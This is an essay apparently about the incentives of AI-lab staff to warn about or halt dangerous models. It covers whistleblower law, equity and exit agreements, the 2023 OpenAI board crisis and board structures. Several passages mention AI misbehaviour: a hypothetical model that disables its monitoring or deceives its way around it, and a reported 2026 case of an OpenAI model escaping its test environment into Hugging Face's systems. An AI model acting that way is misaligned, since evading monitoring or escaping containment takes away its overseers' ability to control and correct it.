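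In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either, so the dismissal may discourage them from objecting even if OpenAI's account is true.

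Reporting anonymously would lower the risk. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law (text on FindLaw) also requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

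This gets a warning past an unsympathetic manager, but it may be too slow. With a release three weeks away, the directors might not see the report until the model had been on sale for two months. Anonymity also gives less protection in a small team. If only five people ran the test, her manager can guess who complained.

### Taking it outside

In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, 7 per cent. The figure for employees may be too low, because some journalists credited with a discovery may have had a secret tip from an insider. Employees exposed more because they came across the evidence in their work, whereas outsiders had to search for it. The same is true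 of AI companies, where the people who run the tests see the results first.

The study found only 27 employee whistleblowers. About ten of them, or 37 per cent, hid their identity. (The paper's introduction gives 45 per cent, but the lower figure fits its other numbers.) Of the 17 or so whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Many reported having to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for a Xerox whistleblower said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again".

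The true risk of speaking up may be even higher, because the people who expected the worst treatment presumably kept quiet. But in 29 per cent of the named cases the whistleblower also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether these whistleblowers were fired for speaking up or spoke up because they had been fired.

Large rewards seem to overcome some of this reluctance. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Frauds against the government are especially common in health care, where it pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap remained after accounting for how heavily the government regulates an industry and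 how many layers of management its firms have, and health care did not have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, introduced new protections for whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that these protections had any effect, but their data end in 2004, only two years after the act passed.

The researcher could not expect a reward just for reporting that a model was dangerous. The SEC might pay her one under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 if her company had deceived investors about the model, but not if the company had described it honestly. Paying people for safety warnings would create a new conflict of interest, because they would gain financially from finding danger.

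Evidence that an AI model may be dangerous is harder to act on than evidence of fraud. Falsified accounts show wrongdoing that has already happened, and regulators know how to handle them. An employee worried about a model may have only a few test runs and a prediction about what it might do after release. Her managers may sincerely interpret the same results differently, and the official who receives her report may lack the expertise to judge who is right.

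### Leaving, and speaking afterwards

If the researcher resigns, she loses her salary and the $2 million of unvested shares. She also loses access to the test results and the chance to object to the next model. She keeps her $3 million of vested shares, which give her a reason not to criticise the company.

OpenAI's exit agreements added another cost. In 2024 the company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused, keeping their freedom to criticise the company, risked losing their vested equity. People who leave a company ordinarily lose their unvested shares, but vested equity is pay they have already earned.

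Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI had initially made his equity conditional on signing, as the labour-law blog OnLabor notes, but backed down when the press reported on the agreements. In May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore does not seem to have lost the money.

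The agreements also made it harder for outsiders to interpret silence. Someone who left OpenAI and said nothing critical might have been content with its approach to safety, or might have signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the companies' broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking openly about the risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

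A private company can also put pressure on former staff without cancelling any shares, because it decides who may sell in a tender offer. A former employee with no other buyer may avoid criticizing the company in order to be invited to the next sale. Once the lock-up on Anthropic's shares ends, its former staff will be able to sell on the open market regardless of what they have said about the company.

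### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left with no Anthropic shares, because he had been there for four months and shares began to vest only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

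In a post announcing his resignation, an Anthropic researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The post had more than 115 million views within days. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

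Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He thought an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing on. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction based on the company's incentives, not a report of hidden misconduct. Outsiders can judge much of that argument, but they are less able to judge his account of his colleagues' attitudes.

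Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

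Anthropic's staff can evidently say such things without resigning first. But the company also warns investors about existential risk, so an employee who repeats the warning does little to challenge the company. Hubinger went further by saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Opposing a model's imminent release would be harder still, because it would affect colleagues' work and the next quarter's revenue.

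### What giving up money proves

Someone who gives up a fortune to criticise a company probably believes what they are saying. In a hypothetical group of 100 critics of AI companies, half are sincere and half mainly want attention. If a fifth of the sincere critics and one in 50 of the others would give up $2 million, that makes ten sincere critics and one attention-seeker. About 91 per cent of those who give up the money are therefore sincere, compared with 50 per cent of the whole group.

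Keeping the money is much weaker evidence about a critic's sincerity. Of the 89 critics who kept it, 40 (45 per cent) were sincere, barely below the starting figure. A researcher who waits for her shares to vest before resigning may have children to support or plan to give the money to charity. Dismissing her warning just because Coxon left sooner would be a mistake.

It is also easy to overstate how much an employee sacrifices by resigning. Suppose she receives $4 million of shares that vest over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. If she leaves after four months instead of six, she gives up that $500,000. She also gives up the other $3.5 million, but she would have had to work another three and a half years for it, and another employer may pay her well for those years. Someone who gives up vested shares, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, has already done the work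 to earn them.

People can be sincere and still be wrong, as were the mortgage bankers who bought second homes before the 2008 crash. A critic who has given up a lot for a belief may also find it harder to abandon, just as an employee may after years of working for a company's mission. She is now known for giving up millions to warn the world, and if she changed her mind, she would have to explain why the warning was mistaken.

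A critic's remaining financial interests still matter. Coxon no longer gained from a rise in Anthropic's value, but his OpenAI equity could have gained value if his criticism hurt only Anthropic. However, he criticised both companies and called on researchers at all AI companies to demand different conditions. Acting on his warning would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI equity, which is a good reason to think money did not drive his criticism. The case for slowing down still has to rest on evidence about AI, and his four months at Anthropic added only a little.

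### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ most on whether they protect someone who reports a practice that is dangerous but legal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does a lawful danger count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | No |
| SB 53, for "covered employees" | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53 and dangers from a "catastrophic risk" | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough |
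| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | No |

The researcher tests models for danger, so she is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. Coverage is less clear for someone like Coxon, who worked on training. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The definition generally excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

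She would also need reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

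A model that switches off its monitoring might fit the last of these, but a few test runs would hardly show that 50 people could die. LawAI worries that staff will keep quiet because they can't tell whether a danger is big enough to qualify. An employee who expected 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents, would not meet the threshold.

If the model had used deception to get around its monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report this "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it failed to, any employee could report the failure, whatever their job. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident, so the researcher can't use this route.

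If she reported the danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and then lost her job, SB 53 would help her in court. She would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but a lawsuit for damages is a more serious deterrent. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

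A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her employer identified her and retaliated, and a court found that her belief was sincere but lacked reasonable cause, she would have no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though she had used the channel correctly.

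SB 53 may protect the researcher's job, but even a successful report may not stop the release. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a lower bar than SB 53. A covered person could report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under existing law, it is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have been protected. SB 53 would have required her to foresee a catastrophe, while the federal bill would require only a substantial and specific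 danger.

An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. If the researcher, who earned $400,000 a year, had been out of work for 18 months, the doubled pay would come to $1.2 million before interest, less than the $2 million of unvested shares she would have lost. The bill does not mention shares, so she would have to recover their value as damages or through some other remedy.

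Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress. Senator Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, so an employee deciding in December 2026 should not count on either.

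People in the European Union who report breaches of the AI Act have been protected against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with AI developers can report to the European Commission through a secure online tool. According to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to apply the new protection. The directive does not cover dangers that break no law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A European colleague who thought the company had ignored such a risk could therefore report a breach of the Act, while the researcher in California would have to argue about how many people might die.

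Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who takes a warning to a newspaper or posts it online, as Coxon did. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest, but only if the disclosure concerns a breach of EU law. If the researcher published her test results the day before the release, her employer might well be free to dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidence, even if she was right about the model.

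## When staff act together to sway the company

An AI company can dismiss a researcher who publishes her test results, but it can hardly dismiss everyone who trains its models, because most of its value depends on people who know how to build the next ones. If those people credibly threaten to leave together, they can overrule a board that is legally entitled to ignore them.

A threat to resign together is believable only if leaving would cost the staff little. Suppose 700 employees each have $2 million of unvested shares. One who resigns alone loses the $2 million, and the company loses one engineer. If a rival offers jobs to all 700 and replaces their shares, leaving costs them almost nothing, and the board could be left with a company that has almost no staff. That risk can sway the board even if nobody resigns.

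The staff also have to coordinate, since whoever threatens first is exposed. A public list of names helps, because each signature makes the next one safer. Each signature also makes staying off the list more awkward.

Staff could use their collective power to force a halt or to prevent one. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to reverse a decision by a board that was supposed to put humanity first.

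### Five days at OpenAI

At the time, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold its products. Microsoft had invested heavily in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, Microsoft had approval rights over mergers and changes to the company's structure. The board could still dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft.

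Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, which a jury rejected in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal, testified under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

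The independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the other people he named. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

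The directors were changing who ran the company rather than halting a model, but safety was part of their case. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever's report also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed Altman's removal, and that night they told Murati, their choice as interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid". Murati gave Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes' warning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat. He and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, quit within hours. That weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

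Many employees were also about to make a lot of money. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a tender offer valuing the company at $86 billion was in its final stages. According to HRKatha, the valuation had been about $28 billion in April, so shares worth $1 million then might now have sold for around $3 million. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or to go ahead at a lower price.

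Microsoft spent Saturday preparing a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Divided evenly among OpenAI's 770 employees, that would be about $32 million each, though the leaders would presumably have received far more than most.

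The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, but the talks soon ended. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that Toner was the most supportive, but Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. In 2026 Nadella told the court, "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

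The staff's letter to the board began circulating on Monday. Its signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. An early version had nearly 500 names. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, though he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal.

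On Tuesday Altman negotiated a new board while texting Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who approved some candidates and rejected others. He returned as chief executive that night, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track. Staff later got an extra month to decide whether to sell.

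Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). As a director who gave in, Toner has some reason to stress how strong the pressure was, but Nadella also testified that he had expected the staff to leave en masse.

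The staff's threat also gave Microsoft influence over a board on which it had no seat. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella admitted objecting to two possible directors because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He also said that Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations. That was formally true, but OpenAI had reason to listen because Microsoft had just offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

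### Why nearly everyone signed

Several motives could have produced the same 747 signatures, but they lead to different predictions.

| Possible motive | What one would expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Money | People with the most shares to sell signed first, and recent recruits with few shares signed late or not at all |
| Loyalty to Altman | Staff would have rejected any other chief executive, even with the share sale guaranteed |
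| Peer pressure | Support would have been much lower in a secret ballot |
| The board's silence about its reasons | Many signers would have changed their minds after reading Sutskever's memo |
| Fear that OpenAI would collapse | Staff would have accepted Altman's removal if they had expected their colleagues to stay |

Peer pressure explains the later signatures better than the early ones. Even if the last 250 or so people signed only because others had, nearly 500 employees, almost two-thirds of the company, had signed before them. Employees had also begun threatening to resign before the letter existed or Microsoft had made a public offer. But the share sale was in doubt from the moment Altman lost his job, so the timing does not show whether loyalty or money motivated them.

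The board's silence must have mattered to some people. Nadella could not get a clear explanation either, and he called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever must have had another reason to sign, since he had written the memo himself. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

He also denied having worried about losing his equity. His lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence about his own motives may be honest, but he had a conflict of interest when he gave it.

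An employee who believed that 700 colleagues were about to leave had a good reason to sign even if she did not think the board was wrong, because bringing Altman back might be the only way to save the company. Her signature then made collapse look more likely to the next person. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). So the letter is poor evidence of how many staff thought Altman should have kept his job.

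Microsoft's offer makes it harder to judge how much money influenced staff. If Microsoft was going to match their pay and unvested equity, they risked little by threatening to leave, but they also had less financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. They probably still stood to gain more financially from his return than from moving to Microsoft. The tender offer would pay cash within weeks, while Microsoft's promise was at most a day old when they signed, and its plan may not have covered shares that had already vested.

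Some people act against their own financial interest. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that "a large fraction" of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. But these twelve volunteered, so they are weak evidence of how the other several hundred would act.

OpenAI could test the financial explanation by comparing when people signed with how many shares they held. It would have to compare people who joined at about the same time, because long-serving staff had both more shares and longer ties to Altman. Researchers could also ask signers, in confidence, whether they would sign again now that the board's reasons are public, but the roughly tenfold rise in OpenAI's valuation since they signed would influence their answers.

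### Would staff walk out over a halt?

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff cited the remark against the board in their letter.

Toner had a point in principle, because an organisation whose duty is to humanity may have to accept its own destruction if carrying on would be worse. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but he was sure that the company was not in them. A board that ordered a halt would have to persuade its staff that the circumstances were that extreme.

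A board that wanted to halt development might find it easier to win staff support than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, when they fired the chief executive. It could publish alarming test results, and the chief executive might be on its side. But a halt would threaten the staff's shares and work more directly than a change of leader, and perhaps for much longer.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a blog post written after the crisis, argues that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash of similar size. The pause would most affect the staff who train the most advanced models, and they tend to have the status and long-standing connections to rally their colleagues. They could also take valuable skills and inside knowledge to rivals that had not paused. A company that expected this would have a strong reason never to pause, and any company that did would keep losing staff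 to those rivals.

The departures would also undo some of the safety benefit. Suppose a company halts for a year and 200 of its researchers join a rival that already has 2,000. If research speeds up in proportion to staff, the rival does a year's work in about eleven months. The gain could be larger if the new arrivals bring ideas the rival lacks, or smaller if its progress depends mainly on computing power. Another worry in the post is that more companies would reach the dangerous stage of development, and any of them might fail to stop there.

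The post's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how these companies run themselves. The argument also depends on a rival that is hiring, so it applies much more to a halt by one company than to a halt by all of them. It also assumes the researchers would rather keep building than stop. Some would, but a researcher who had seen the alarming results herself might be relieved by a halt.

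### Keeping people through a halt

The cheapest proposed remedy is to tell recruits on their first day that the company expects to stop development at some point, and that their shares may then lose much of their value. People who could not accept this might turn down the job, and those who stayed would have less reason to feel cheated. But a warning does not reduce the loss, and recruits may forget it if the shares rise for five years. The post suggests keeping the warning current, for example with an internal betting market on the chance of a halt, so that staff could prepare.

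Another remedy is to give staff other work. In a discussion below the post, one participant suggests assigning every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if development stops. A second points out that software companies regularly move people between very different teams and that many jobs would hardly change, since the work of keeping servers running is much the same whatever runs on them. The company could also keep selling its existing models and develop narrower ones, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins. This would preserve some revenue and protect part of the share price.

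It is less clear that good model-builders would make good safety researchers. They might also continue their old work and call it safety research, because much research that makes models safer also makes them more capable. A company would need to decide what the halt forbids before anyone starts arguing for exceptions.

Anthropic could afford to keep paying salaries. If its 5,300 employees earned $400,000 each in cash, a full year's pay would total $2.1 billion. The post suggests paid leave for unhappy staff, which would also keep them from working for rivals for as long as they chose to stay.

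Compensating staff for lost equity is much harder. A 60 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would take about $140 billion off its $232.5 billion pool of employee equity, well over the $81 billion value of the company's share offering. If a short delay caused a 5 per cent fall, the company might manage to compensate staff at a cost of about $12 billion, but not for a long halt.

The company would therefore have to deal with staff equity before a halt was in sight. Participants in the discussion suggest paying staff mainly in money that keeps its value and buying back the shares they already own. OpenAI's purchase of about $7 billion of staff shares in 2026 was a small step in this direction, though it was apparently meant to prepare for a listing. Regularly scheduled buybacks would be fairer than a rush of purchases just before a halt, when the company would be spending other shareholders'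 money on shares it expected to fall in price.

One objection is that a company that halts is already giving up its lead and cannot afford to spend billions on people who are not building anything. Another is that few people know how to train the largest models only because few have had enough computing power, so newcomers could eventually replace the staff the company keeps out of the market. Both objections are stronger against a long halt. During a three-month halt, salaries would cost Anthropic about $500 million on the same assumption, and newcomers would have little time to learn.

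### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff of several companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in favour of being able to slow down. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A copy of the list of signatories from 28 July has 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison.

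The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among other companies, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pachocki and Sutskever, who had been on opposite sides when OpenAI's crisis began, both signed. Pachocki had resigned in protest and was now OpenAI's chief scientist, while Sutskever now ran his own company. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

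The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they set no deadline and did not threaten to leave.

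The signatories also had their employers' approval. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing was therefore unlikely to harm anyone's career at either company. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers or online abuse, or valued their privacy.

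Signing was also much cheaper for staff than backing a halt at their own company. Suppose again that an employee would lose $3 million on her shares if her company stopped alone. If her support for a halt had a 1 in 100 chance of bringing it about, it would cost her $30,000 on average. Now suppose that she would lose only $2 million in an industry-wide slowdown, because no rival would take her company's customers, and that the whole statement raised the chance of a slowdown by two percentage points. The statement would then cost her $40,000 on average, but her own signature would account for only about 1/1,200 of that, or about $33.

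These figures are invented. A joint slowdown might cost her more than a halt by her company alone, since she could not take her skills to a rival, but that loss would be distant and uncertain. Rules for every company could even benefit the leading ones, if the rules stopped smaller rivals from catching up.

A signature that risks little is weak evidence of what the signer would sacrifice, but signers may oppose a halt at their own company without being hypocrites. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory. Suppose a company gains 3 if it races while its rival stops, 2 if both stop, 1 if both race and nothing if it stops alone. It does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both companies would prefer stopping together to racing together. Staff who accepted these numbers would sensibly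 oppose stopping alone and support a binding rule for both. But if they thought racing would probably kill everyone, they would have to replace the 3 and the 1 with large losses, and stopping alone might become the better choice.

A better test of the signatories' commitment is whether they support specific rules that would soon bind their own company. People who mainly want to appear responsible can sign a general statement and then find fault with every bill.

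### The campaigns of autumn 2026

Some of OpenAI's researchers seem to have passed that test. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent auditing. Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

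It is unclear how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the speed of its technological advances ultimately drove its policy. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to public anger about AI and to safety incidents. Once they expected some regulation anyway, they had a commercial reason to help write it. The cancelled donation is harder to explain that way, though Brockman may have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

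As in 2023, the researchers had influence because they would be hard to replace. Some of the most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. People this rich can also afford to lose a job, although their unvested shares may give them a strong reason to stay.

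On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have made colleagues more careful about speaking out. At Anthropic, by contrast, several staff had publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns after his resignation and kept their jobs.

Supporting a bill is still much easier than forcing a halt. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue the same work at Microsoft and have their unvested equity replaced. Researchers who wanted their company to stop would have nowhere comparable to go. If they joined a rival, they would be helping it race, and few employers outside the industry would match their pay. They could stay and refuse to work on a particular model, but the company could try to replace them.

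This leverage may not last. At Anthropic, AI agents already work far more hours than employees do. If agents could keep research going after a walkout, a board could order a halt with less fear of losing staff to rivals, and executives could more safely ignore staff who wanted to stop.

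## Boards and trusts without a financial stake

Even a board that no longer feared a walkout might not want a halt, because directors who own shares have much the same reasons for reluctance as their staff. One remedy is to leave the decision to people who would not lose money from a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this, and have changed their arrangements as they grew. Google DeepMind has no such body. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

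A director with no shares still needs the legal power to stop a project and enough information to know when to do so. Even then, her decision may not last long enough to matter if the people who would lose from a halt can replace her or change the rules.

### OpenAI's early rules

When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold a stake in the subsidiary at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as how much to pay out to investors and staff. This restriction would probably have applied to a halt on safety grounds, since a halt would have cost investors money for the sake of the mission.

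Of the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023, Brockman and Sutskever held equity, so on this reading neither could have voted on a halt. Altman could have voted because he held no shares directly. But he ran the company and his reputation depended on its success, and a rule about shares doesn't cover that kind of interest.

OpenAI also capped what investors and staff could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, though Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) notes that the size of the cap is not transparent. A cap can make investors more careful once they are close to it. If an investor's stake has reached her cap of $1 billion, a risky release that might double the company's value would bring her nothing more, while an accident could wipe out her stake. An investor far below her cap would still gain from the release like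 an ordinary shareholder.

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had no financial stake in OpenAI, but within five days they agreed to reinstate him under pressure from people with large stakes.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control. According to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit would have received equity in exchange and used it to pay for separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise more money. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including at least three Nobel laureates, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan (Weiss, 2026). The attorneys general could intervene because they supervise charities, and control of OpenAI was one of the charity's most valuable assets.

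OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different one in October. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which removed the caps on returns, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main terms of the agreement with California. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

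The conditions that Delaware's attorney general published also changed the duties of directors at OpenAI's commercial company. On questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit on every question, including safety. On paper, an OpenAI director has the clearer duty to stop an unsafe release. But somebody first has to classify the decision as a safety question, and a director who wants the release to go ahead could describe it as a question of competition or product quality.

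OpenAI's mission has also become vaguer. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* notes that OpenAI removed a commitment to safety from its mission statement, along with a phrase about being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors, and interprets this as putting profit ahead of safety. That may be too strong, since OpenAI still mentions safety when it explains its mission, and AI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit humanity. But the change makes it easier to argue that a risky release serves the mission because it would bring large benefits sooner.

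### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Management makes the initial decision on whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, but only if it learns of a reason to.

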